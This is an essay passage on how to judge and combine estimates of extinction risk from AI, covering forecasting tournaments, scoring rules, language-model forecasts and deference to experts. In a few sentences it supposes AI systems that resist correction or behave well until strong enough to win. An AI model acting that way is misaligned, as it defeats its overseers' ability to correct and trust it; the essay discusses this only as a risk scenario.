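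*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reproduces instructions for AI forecasters that list the two qualities a Brier score rewards. One is calibration, and the other is resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who says 50% each morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella, and scores 0.25. Someone who says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest is equally well calibrated if it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, and gets the better score of 0.09.

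### Thirty-eight settled questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament on existential risk had known answers. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises how well participants predicted the answers.

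Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary), a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is like coming third from the bottom in a group of a hundred.

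A lay person's short-term forecasts therefore deserve much less weight. But the public's estimates of extinction don't look like those of a much less accurate group. The graduates' estimate of 2% for extinction by AI lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, were more accurate than the typical individual participant. They did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individuals. That was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, but it wasn't enough to beat the trend rule.

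The no-change rule is a poor guide to extinction, despite its success. It gives extinction a probability of zero every year, and it is right in every year that anyone survives to check it. The same is true of Huang's estimate of zero.

The forecasters' largest errors about AI were all in the same direction. Three of the four results below are scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

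| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. The experts had given each result between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. The four results aren't independent, because they all reflect the same fact, that language models improved faster than people expected in 2022. Together they favour the experts by a ratio much closer to 4 to 1 than to the roughly 65 to 1 that Bayes' rule would give if they were independent.

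The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In all these cases the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI. The sceptics' low estimates of extinction risk in the long debates of 2023 rested on the same expectation that the world usually changes slowly.

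The AI results aren't evidence that the experts are right about extinction too, because the settled questions are only about how fast AI improves. The two groups disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the world.

People can learn from errors of this kind if they find out about them soon enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an earlier experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. At first, actual scores were at the extreme high end of what both AI researchers and superforecasters had predicted. By the second year the AI researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters still predicted too little progress. Knowing the field seems to have helped people learn from the feedback, at least on that kind of question.

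The most important result for judging p(doom) is that the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, so neither side can say that the good forecasters agree with it. The tournament had earlier seemed to support the sceptics, because the participants who best predicted one another's answers gave lower estimates of extinction, but accuracy about the world shows no such pattern.

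A weak link could still exist. Thirty-eight questions are few for telling skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and luck in the ranking pushes any correlation towards zero. More of the tournament's questions will settle in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one, because both groups expected that.

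### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor think that even an excellent record would not validate an extinction estimate, because scoring rules barely penalize people for exaggerating rare risks. Suppose forecaster A puts the risk of extinction by AI at 1%, forecaster B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better record. A may have the better record because A forecasts everyday events more accurately, while still overestimating rare ones ten-thousandfold.

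To show how hard this is to detect, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of everything they are asked about. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. They calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

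Their calculation compares the size of F's lead with the size of the luck. F and G differ only on the one question in a hundred whose true chance is below 1%. If that chance is p, F's expected lead on the logarithmic score is

p × ln(p / 0.01) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / 0.99)

The lead averages about 0.000025 per question over all questions, including the 99% on which it is zero. Because each event either happens or doesn't, luck typically moves F's score on a single question about 0.5 away from its average, 20,000 times the average lead.

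The effect of luck on an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor have F and G answer different sets of questions, so their luck is independent, and the difference between their average scores over N questions each has a typical error of 0.5 × √(2/N). For F to come out ahead 95% of the time, the lead has to be about 1.64 times that error, which requires about two billion questions each. Narayanan and Kapoor's footnote gives a hundred million because it uses only powers of 1% and drops the constant multipliers. By itself, this correction strengthens their case, since it raises the number of questions needed.

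In a real tournament, though, F and G would answer the same questions. On 99 questions in 100 they would give the same forecast and get the same score whatever happened, so luck on those questions cancels out. The typical error per question falls from about 0.5 to about 0.005, and the number of questions needed falls to roughly 110,000, or about 80,000 with the Brier score.

| Forecasts needed for a 95% chance that F outscores G | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
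|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, with the constants kept | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with a true chance below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

These figures are rough, but a simple calculation shows why the last two rows make sense. Among 100,000 questions, about 1,000 have a true chance below 1%. Those chances average half a per cent, so about five of the events will happen. G said 1% each time and so expects ten. If G were right, five or fewer would happen only about one time in fifteen, so we would have fairly good reason to doubt G's estimates. The other 99,000 questions provide no evidence about the difference.

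A hundred thousand questions is still far too many for human forecasters, who had 172 in the 2022 tournament and seldom had time to think hard about all of them. A tournament that asked only about rare events would need about a thousand, which is a lot but not absurd. It would need fewer still if the exaggeration were extreme. Suppose we ask A and B about 300 unrelated events, each with a true chance of about one in a million. A, who gives each of them 1%, expects three to happen, and if A were right, the chance that none happened would be less than 5%. So the pair that Narayanan and Kapoor start with, at 1% and one in a million, is one of the easier pairs to tell apart on questions like these. Separating one in 100,000 from one in a million takes about 300,000 events, because someone who says one in 100,000 expects only three of that many to happen.

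The bias can therefore be detected, but not from ordinary records of past accuracy. And finding that A exaggerates the chance of 300 unlikely events doesn't show that A exaggerates the chance of extinction, since A may have reasons in that case that were missing in the others.

Their other objection to track records, which doesn't depend on arithmetic, is that skill at one kind of prediction doesn't carry over to a very different kind. If somebody with a superb record on elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't become more worried about aliens. They accept that skill can carry over between similar questions, so a person who has been good at predicting AI milestones will probably be good at predicting the next ones. Defenders of p(doom) can build on this a little. We have reason to discount assurances that AI is mostly hype from someone who has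 been surprised by every advance since 2021, and to discount the alarm of someone who predicted general AI by 2023.

Even forecasts of milestones can be less informative than they look. On the forecasting site Metaculus, over 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance that machines will match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, because the question defines a match by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, a definition they thought too weak to matter for policy. A forecaster who scores well on this question has shown an understanding of exam results. In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor republished the argument as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, saying that estimates of extinction had become no more rigorous in two years. They object to numbers for existential risk from AI but not to forecasting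 in general, and they praised the institute's expert panel, which Narayanan advises.

### What it costs to say zero

Scoring rules differ greatly in how they penalize underestimates. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets a penalty of minus infinity, and no later success can make up for it. Metaculus uses the rule partly for that reason. A forecast of one in a million is also risky. If the event happens, that forecast scores −13.8, compared with −4.6 for a forecast of 1%. If the event doesn't happen, it scores only about 0.01 higher than the 1% forecast. It would therefore take about 900 non-events for the one-in-a-million forecaster to make up the ground lost to the 1% forecaster on a single event.

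The Brier score penalizes a confident mistake much less than the logarithmic score does, because no forecast can score worse than 1. When the event happens, a forecast of zero scores 1 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.98. If both forecasters keep giving the same estimates, the one who says zero makes up that difference after about 200 events that don't happen. Anyone comparing two people's records therefore needs to know which rule produced them, since a person who dismisses unlikely events can have a respectable Brier score and a terrible logarithmic score.

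Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to infer that a forecaster who isn't sure of the right number will protect themselves by choosing one near the top of the range, and that this inflates estimates of extinction. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. The forecast with the best expected score under either rule is the average, 0.37%, and moving up to 1% makes the expected score worse. They concede in a footnote that the rules encourage people to report the mean, and object only that the median, here 0.1%, may be closer to what we call a person's belief. But the mean is the right figure for the same reason it was for Bates's 5,000 runs, and a forecaster who reports it isn't hedging.

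A forecaster who wrongly puts the risk of extinction at zero will never lose points for it, because no one will be left to score the forecast. But a forecaster who says 10% loses a little with every decade that passes without extinction. If forecasters cared only about their eventual score, they would have an incentive to give lower estimates. The inflated estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor fear could still come from habit, if people who have learned on ordinary questions never to go near zero do the same here.

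### Starting from smaller disasters

Harford suggests getting round the problem by scoring forecasters on smaller catastrophes. If AI causes losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives often enough to count, we might learn something from those events about larger ones.

This is one of the attractions of the project he calls the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. Its official name is the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) announced it on 11 September. The institute asks four leading language models for the probability of harms of different sizes and kinds, including epidemics caused by people, cyberattacks and incidents in which AI systems act against their users' wishes. It reports the median of the four answers and repeats the exercise regularly. At the launch the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable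 5.1 and Opus 5, so two came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the results were:

| Deadline | AIRO, September 2026 | The institute's expert panel, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Twelve days later, Harford gave the 2050 figure as less than 5%, so the forecasts may have changed in between. The four models' forecasts also differed, ranging from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

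AI forecasters have a big advantage that bears directly on the problem of F and G, because they can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. Researchers could ask them about a thousand rare events and see whether they exaggerate the probabilities. Their general skill is also impressive and has improved quickly. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own contests, found that the site's best human forecasters were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026. In July, an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's running test of forecasting.

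But the models have matched superforecasters only on a particular kind of question. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and generates others automatically from databases of armed conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that only a fraction of the questions have been settled, mostly those with the shortest deadlines and those drawn from databases. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the comparison, but the point is fair. If a model predicts next month's inflation as well as a superforecaster, we can trust it on extinction about as far as we can trust a superforecaster, and superforecasters' short-term accuracy had no visible connection with their views on extinction.

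Scores for forecasts of smaller AI harms would be more relevant, and some will be available soon. In the expert panel's ninth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert predicted $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Within a few years we will know which experts understood how AI affects fraud.

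To use that knowledge to estimate losses a thousand or a million times larger, we have to assume that large disasters have much the same causes as small ones. AIRO counts a harm as reaching a given size through deaths, illness or economic damage. One of its thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, so a cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $220 billion would count. A forecaster could therefore predict harms of this size very well by understanding banks and software, and know nothing about what would make an AI system lethal.

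Many experts don't seem to believe that past accuracy can vouch for an extinction estimate, since the disasters the panel expects first are infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, while extinction scenarios usually involve systems that resist correction. If a power grid fails because a badly tested program misread a sensor, we learn that companies deploy AI carelessly, but not whether a much more capable system would try to resist correction.

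We can also learn only so much from small disasters, even if their causes are similar, because forecasters already expect them. The panel's median estimates were a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by then. Any such catastrophe would also pass the lower threshold. If one expert held both median estimates, learning that the lower threshold will be passed would raise their estimate of the catastrophe only from 2% to 3.2% (2 divided by 62). Learning that it won't be passed would lower the estimate to zero, but we can't learn that until 2050.

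Extrapolating from smaller harms to extinction also assumes that likelihood keeps falling at the same rate over a range of sizes nobody has observed. Going from a thousand deaths to the whole of humanity takes about seven tenfold steps. If each larger harm is half as likely as the one ten times smaller, the last is about 1/128 as likely as the first. If each is a fifth as likely, the last is about 1/78,000 as likely, roughly 600 times less than with the first ratio. A few decades of accidents might show which ratio holds for the first two or three steps. Extending it to the rest is the same kind of extrapolation that made the terrorism curve so unreliable, and here the technology is changing as well.

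It also isn't clear that small disasters make large ones more likely. Some of the panel's forecasters expect early disasters to frighten governments into acting, which could make the century safer even after a decade of accidents. Someone who instead fears a capable system that behaves well until it is strong enough to win wouldn't expect a series of growing accidents first, so their absence wouldn't be reassuring. Accidents would change these two people's estimates in different ways, and a record of predicting accidents correctly wouldn't show which of them was right.

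AIRO's largest disaster is the death of about 800 million people. Killing everyone would mean only about ten times as many deaths, but it would require something that keeps killing after trade and governments have collapsed and the survivors have scattered to places that are hard to reach. In 2022, superforecasters thought AI was nearly six times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, and AI experts thought it was four times as likely. Those ratios are also guesses, and no smaller disaster could test them.

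## How a non-specialist can use other people's estimates

A lay person may hear 10% from one apparent expert and a fraction of one per cent from another. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice who has no opinions in the experts' field, or none worth relying on, and no time to become an expert can choose between such rivals. The philosopher John Hardwig had earlier concluded that a lay person's trust in experts is necessarily blind, but Goldman thinks that goes too far. Jurors who didn't see a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Similarly, novices who lack an expert's reasons can have grounds for thinking that the expert has good ones.

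Goldman suggests judging experts by their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records. A non-specialist can try all of these on AI risk, with mixed results.

### What a novice can check

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can. Arguments about AI catastrophe contain more exoteric statements than, say, arguments about the chemistry of a drug. A novice can't tell whether current training methods would give a far more capable system the goals its makers intended. But a newspaper reader can judge about as well as an engineer whether companies will slow down while their rivals don't, or whether governments will act on an early warning.

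Novices who don't understand a subject can still watch how experts respond to each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, Goldman thinks this is a reasonable sign, though not proof, that the first knows more. He warns that quick, smooth answers may reflect debating practice rather than knowledge, which is a good reason to prefer written exchanges.

In October 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about AI in open letters. Pinker objects that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow until it becomes omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3,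 that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that AI will pass human intelligence at some point. A reader with no training can see that this answers the objection about a single quantity but not the one about the limits set by experiment. Alexander also calls Pinker's writing on the subject "dishonorable", which has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

Scoring exchanges this way may favor people who worry about AI. They have spent much more time on these arguments than people who don't, so they may win some exchanges only because they face few well-prepared opponents.

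Credentials help less in judging estimates of AI risk than they do in medicine. Goldman treats a degree or a professional licence as a form of agreement, in which established experts certify that somebody has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. Hinton's Nobel Prize recognises his work on machine learning, but no university or academy can certify that somebody is good at predicting extinction. A field can also have many people with credentials but doubtful expertise, and Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's criticism of mental health professionals as an example.

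Goldman distinguishes experts who know the right answers to a field's main questions from those who know the evidence and how the leading researchers interpret it. Nobody can yet identify who knows the right answer about AI extinction, but we can look for people who know the evidence. One test is whether they can summarise their opponents' case in terms the opponents would accept.

Goldman illustrates the influence of interests with a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Readers of the drug reports know that drug companies benefit from favourable conclusions. The direction of bias is harder to judge with AI, since insiders have reasons both to overstate the danger and to understate it.

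People with no stake in the AI industry are useful sources. On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the danger from AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, presents the letter as an answer to people who suspect that the warnings are company hype. He writes that mathematicians can see for themselves that the speed of development is worrying. Terence Tao, who published Green's post on his blog, supports the letter but couldn't sign it because he has worked with the AI industry. The letter is good evidence that worry about AI isn't just marketing, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, because the mathematicians' first-hand experience is of AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

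People who advise others on whom to trust can have financial interests too. Hanania's article on what non-experts should do when AI researchers disagree carried an advertisement from its sponsor, Mechanize, which was recruiting software engineers at $300,000 to $400,000 a year. Readers should know about the sponsorship, though it doesn't make him wrong.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't judge the prediction "There will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130" today, but anybody in Santa Fe will be able to check it on that day. If somebody repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can infer that the person knows something. The same method works for predictions about what AI will be able to do by a certain date. But nobody would be left to check a prediction of extinction, and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on settled questions had no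 visible connection with people's extinction estimates.

A track record also has to be complete. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who tried to base predictions on Isaac Newton's physics. The method didn't work especially well, so Babson built a reputation by heavily advertising his successful forecasts. A novice who hears that somebody "predicted ChatGPT" should ask what else that person predicted.

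At least one philosopher has objected that novices can't rely on tests like Goldman's, because applying them well takes expertise. Someone who thinks Alexander won the exchange with Pinker may have missed a flaw that a specialist would see at once. The objection is fair, and the tests are more dependable for ruling out bad reasons to trust someone, such as fame or a polished manner, than for deciding who won an argument.

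### When more agreement adds nothing

The remaining test is how many experts agree. Many people rely on it most, but Goldman thinks it often misleads them. If you hear a rumour from one person, hearing it from three more who heard it in the same place gives you no more reason to believe it. Likewise, if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that nobody will learn to control superintelligence in time. Dana, a researcher, says that nobody will, and you judge that Dana would be four times as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false. By Bayes' rule, your odds rise from 1:4 to 4:4, or 50%. Then Eli, who is as reliable as Dana but has done separate experiments, says the same. Your odds rise to 16:4, or 80%.

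But if Eli just repeats Dana, he would agree whether or not the claim was true, so you should stay at 50%. The same holds if he repeats Dana only 80% of the time, as long as he is equally likely to do so whether the claim is true or false. A hundred people who repeat Dana in this way would also leave you at 50%. Eli's agreement should count only to the extent that he would have noticed if Dana were wrong. If he listened to Dana's reasons, looked for flaws and would have spoken up if he had found one, his agreement should move you above 50%, though usually not all the way to 80%.

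A small group's opinion can therefore count for more than a large group's. Goldman assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions than evolutionary scientists do, so he says that a novice would have no reason to side with the creationists even if they were the larger group.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's claim that followers' opinions never add anything. He thinks Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples don't support the claim. Followers can add something if they have chosen their leader carefully. Suppose a hundred engineers adopt a colleague's view on AI risk because they have often checked that colleague's work and found it sound. Even if none of them has thought about extinction, their trust is evidence of the colleague's skill, though only at the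 kind of work they checked.

Much of the apparent agreement on 10% isn't independent. When Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", he was responding to Hubinger's claim, which an interviewer had put to him. He may well have come to a similar view years before, but his answer isn't a second independent estimate.

The clearest example comes from AI systems. In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, word for word. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, without web access.

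| Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 241 language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 23.0 | 4.6 |

Kauk doubts that the models reached their similar answers separately, though such agreement among 241 people who had answered separately would be striking evidence. The models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and the question and its published answers may have been in their training data. He thinks their estimate plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, further shaped when developers trained the models to behave well. Answers from models released since March 2026 varied about 40% less than those from older models, but the typical estimate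 was no higher.

Some of Kauk's results don't fit the idea that models simply copy published estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. The higher estimates might reflect a better grasp of the danger or more training on what worried people write. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its best guess but raised the top of its plausible range. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates stay similar if developers keep published figures out of the training data.

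Until somebody does that, a person who asks three chatbots and gets about 10% from each should treat the answers as roughly one opinion, which mostly summarizes other people's. Citing the answers as support for the surveys is worse than counting them as three opinions, because it probably counts the surveys twice.

### Putting 10% and 0.001% together

Suppose a reader has two estimates from people who seem equally trustworthy and didn't copy each other. One is 10% and the other is 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. Their ordinary average is about 5%.

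Many forecasters prefer to combine estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds instead of a simple average of the probabilities. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 10% becomes 1 to 9 and 0.001% becomes 1 to 99,999. Multiplying the two gives 1 to 899,991, and the square root is about 1 to 949, which is a probability of about 0.1%. The simple average is about 5%, nearly fifty times as high.

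The best argument for the geometric mean is that it reflects differences between very small estimates. If one person says 10%, the ordinary average is about 5% whether a sceptic says 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. If the sceptic has a good reason for being so confident, the ordinary average loses that information. The geometric mean has also done better in practice. A forecaster who compared the methods on 847 settled Metaculus questions got a Brier score of 0.116 with the geometric mean of the odds and 0.122 with the ordinary average (lower is better). But the gap is small, and ordinary forecasting questions rarely produce estimates that differ ten-thousandfold.

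*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite. If one of your experts is roughly right and you can't tell which, the ordinary average is correct. The geometric mean of the odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and each of three experts gives a different candidate a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of the odds gives every candidate 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%. One careless person who says "one in a trillion" can also pull the geometric mean arbitrarily low, while nobody can move an ordinary average of many people's estimates very much.

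In one thought experiment, two surveyors inspect the house where you are about to sleep. One gives it an even chance of collapsing tonight, and the other says one in a trillion. The geometric mean of their estimates is about one in a million. If you relied on that figure you would go to bed, but most people would find another house.

A commenter on the essay responds with an example about a lottery. If nine people say your ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a tenth person says 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 100, and relying on it would lead you to foolishly buy many tickets. The example shows that an ordinary average is reliable only if each estimate deserves equal weight. Nobody who knows how lotteries work should give the tenth person's estimate as much weight as the others.

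For AI risk, the ordinary average seems a better starting point than the geometric mean, because people who estimate 10% and people who estimate 0.001% mostly have different pictures of the world, and at most one picture can be right. The geometric mean of those two estimates is 0.1%. A weighted average gives 0.1% only if the 10% estimate gets a weight of about 1%, so anyone who uses the geometric mean here is acting as if they were 99% sure that the sceptic is right, and they should be able to justify that confidence.

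Sometimes the best combined estimate lies outside the range of the individual ones. Suppose two researchers both began at 10%, found independent pieces of evidence and moved to 25%. Each piece of evidence tripled the odds, so together they raise the odds from 1:9 to 9:9, or 50%. If both researchers had read the same paper, the combined estimate would stay at 25%. To choose between 25% and 50%, you need to know where the researchers began and what they have read since, and people who publish a p(doom) rarely report either.

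Estimates from people who influenced one another should get less weight than independent ones. If ten colleagues in one office say 20% and an outsider says 0.2%, the average of all eleven is about 18%. If the ten mostly took their views from one another, it is fairer to count them as one person, which lowers the average to about 10%. This reduces their weight but doesn't remove any bias they share. A reader who thinks the office exaggerates the odds threefold could first change its 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to about 8% (odds of 1 to 12), which makes the combined estimate about 4%. Superforecasters may share a bias too, since in 2022 they expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. A reader who corrects only the group they disagree with will end up close to their original view.

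### One's own reading and the number after listening to others

People often have one estimate based on their own reading of the arguments, sometimes called an inside view, and an all-things-considered estimate that also takes account of what other people think. A blogger who published both in 2026 gave an inside view of 42.22% and an all-things-considered estimate of 17.42%.

One blogger combined an inside-view estimate of a 42.22% chance of disaster with the median superforecaster's estimate of a 0.88% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. For the inside view, the blogger listed claims that would each prevent disaster if true, such as "AI won't be a physical threat", gave each a probability, and multiplied the probabilities that the claims are false. The blogger then gave the superforecaster's estimate 60% of the weight and the inside view 40%, which gives 0.6 × 0.88%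 + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

The blogger admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary, and so is the choice of an ordinary average. Other reasonable choices change the answer a great deal:

| Weight on the superforecasters | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| 60% | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| All | 0.88% | 0.88% |

A year earlier the same blogger had published an estimate of 37.5% based on the arguments and 3.38% all things considered. Their reading of the arguments hardly changed over that year, but their final number rose fivefold. Most of the rise came from a change of method, including how much to trust other people. The blogger had at first been reassured by the silence of AI developers and government officials, assuming they would speak up if they saw a serious danger, but later called this naive because people can see a danger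 and carry on anyway.

The two estimates also measure slightly different things, since killing a tenth of humanity is much easier than ending it. Using a lower figure for the superforecasters would barely change the result, though, because 16.9 of its 17.42 percentage points come from the inside view. In an ordinary weighted average, someone who estimates about 42% and gives that estimate 40% of the weight can't end up below 16.9%, even if everyone else puts the risk at zero.

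Publishing both numbers is good practice, because a reader who saw only the 17.42% might average it with the superforecasters' 0.88%, get about 9%, and count the superforecasters twice. The all-things-considered number is the one to act on, but other people learn more from the inside view, because it adds one more person's assessment of the arguments.

Lay people also have a reason to form their own view of the risk. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, gave a talk called *Will AI end everything?* (2023) that was mostly a guide to making one's own guess. The most common feedback was that it helped people feel they could think about the question themselves instead of deferring. Grace joked that this might be like looking at modern art and feeling that your five-year-old could have done it.

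### A mathematician reads the arguments

Timothy Gowers started from a position that many educated people will recognise. He worried more about climate change than about AI, but he knew that very intelligent people disagreed and had thought about AI much more than he had. When he joined the advisory panel of the new safety institute, he decided to read the arguments rather than adopt their estimates, and in October 2026 he wrote about how far he had got.

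Gowers describes arguments on big questions as coming in layers. The bottom layer is what occurs to people when they first think about the question, the next is the standard replies, and the third is replies to those. His own arguments against extinction came from the bottom layer. In January 2025 he spent three hours recording a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and his main point was roughly that an AI would need to have wants to want to kill us. The recording never appeared, and Gowers thinks this was probably because he had so little to offer beyond such arguments.

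Gowers also admits to having avoided the subject, because if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he would feel obliged to act. He compares this avoidance to refusing to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for fear of having to become a vegetarian. Neither a technical education nor a lack of financial interest removes this bias, which would tend to make people's estimates too low.

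After all this reading, he says he is "far too uncertain" to persuade anybody of a particular position. He hopes only that readers who dismiss the risk for bottom-layer reasons will learn that answers to those reasons exist and that they need to respond to them. Few people are better at following a long argument, and he still couldn't settle the question, which suggests that ability isn't the main obstacle for outsiders.

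His reading also depended on whom he knew. A colleague who had moved into AI safety invited him onto the panel, and a mathematician turning towards safety gave him Yudkowsky and Soares's book at a conference dinner, which he found better than he had expected. A lay reader who wants a fair sample of the arguments may have to seek out the best sceptical writing, because people worried about AI are more likely to hand out books.

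### Reasons not to defer

People who already worry about AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers and to answer surveys about them, so a non-specialist who defers to these experts may partly be deferring to the worry that led them into the field.

*Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, from the Romanian news site Antena 3, summarises a New York Times report on researchers in Berkeley, California, who are looking for mathematical ways to predict what AI systems will do. It reports that critics call the Berkeley safety community an echo chamber whose members share houses, work in the same building and make the same gloomy predictions. Mike Winer, a physicist who gave up a promising career to join them, says that in his experience the people who understand the technology best are the most frightened. Both descriptions could be true. Some people in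 the wider movement have put off having children or stopped saving for retirement, which is good evidence that they are sincere but not that they are right. People who have made such sacrifices for a belief may also find it harder to abandon.

An estimate can also signal which group a person belongs to. Talking Points Memo describes AI staff as sorting themselves into under-10%, over-10% and 50%-plus groups, and suggests that some may pick a figure such as 27% to stand out. The description is satirical, but where such groups exist, changing an estimate may also mean changing groups.

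Social pressure can also push estimates down. Outside these circles, the idea that machines will kill everyone sounds like science fiction, and a person can lose standing by taking it seriously. In one online discussion, a participant said they had read the arguments, arrived at a fairly high probability, and then lowered it to about 5% because they worried about groupthink. Another asked why they had chosen 5% rather than 0.1%, and suspected that people use 5% to mean "can't rule it out". Readers who routinely discount experts' estimates also give experts a reason to exaggerate them.

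Because of these pressures, an estimate is more informative when it is unpopular in the estimator's own circle. A superforecaster who, like Peter McCluskey, is more worried than other superforecasters has probably had to defend that view to colleagues, and so has a safety researcher who thinks the risk is under 1%.

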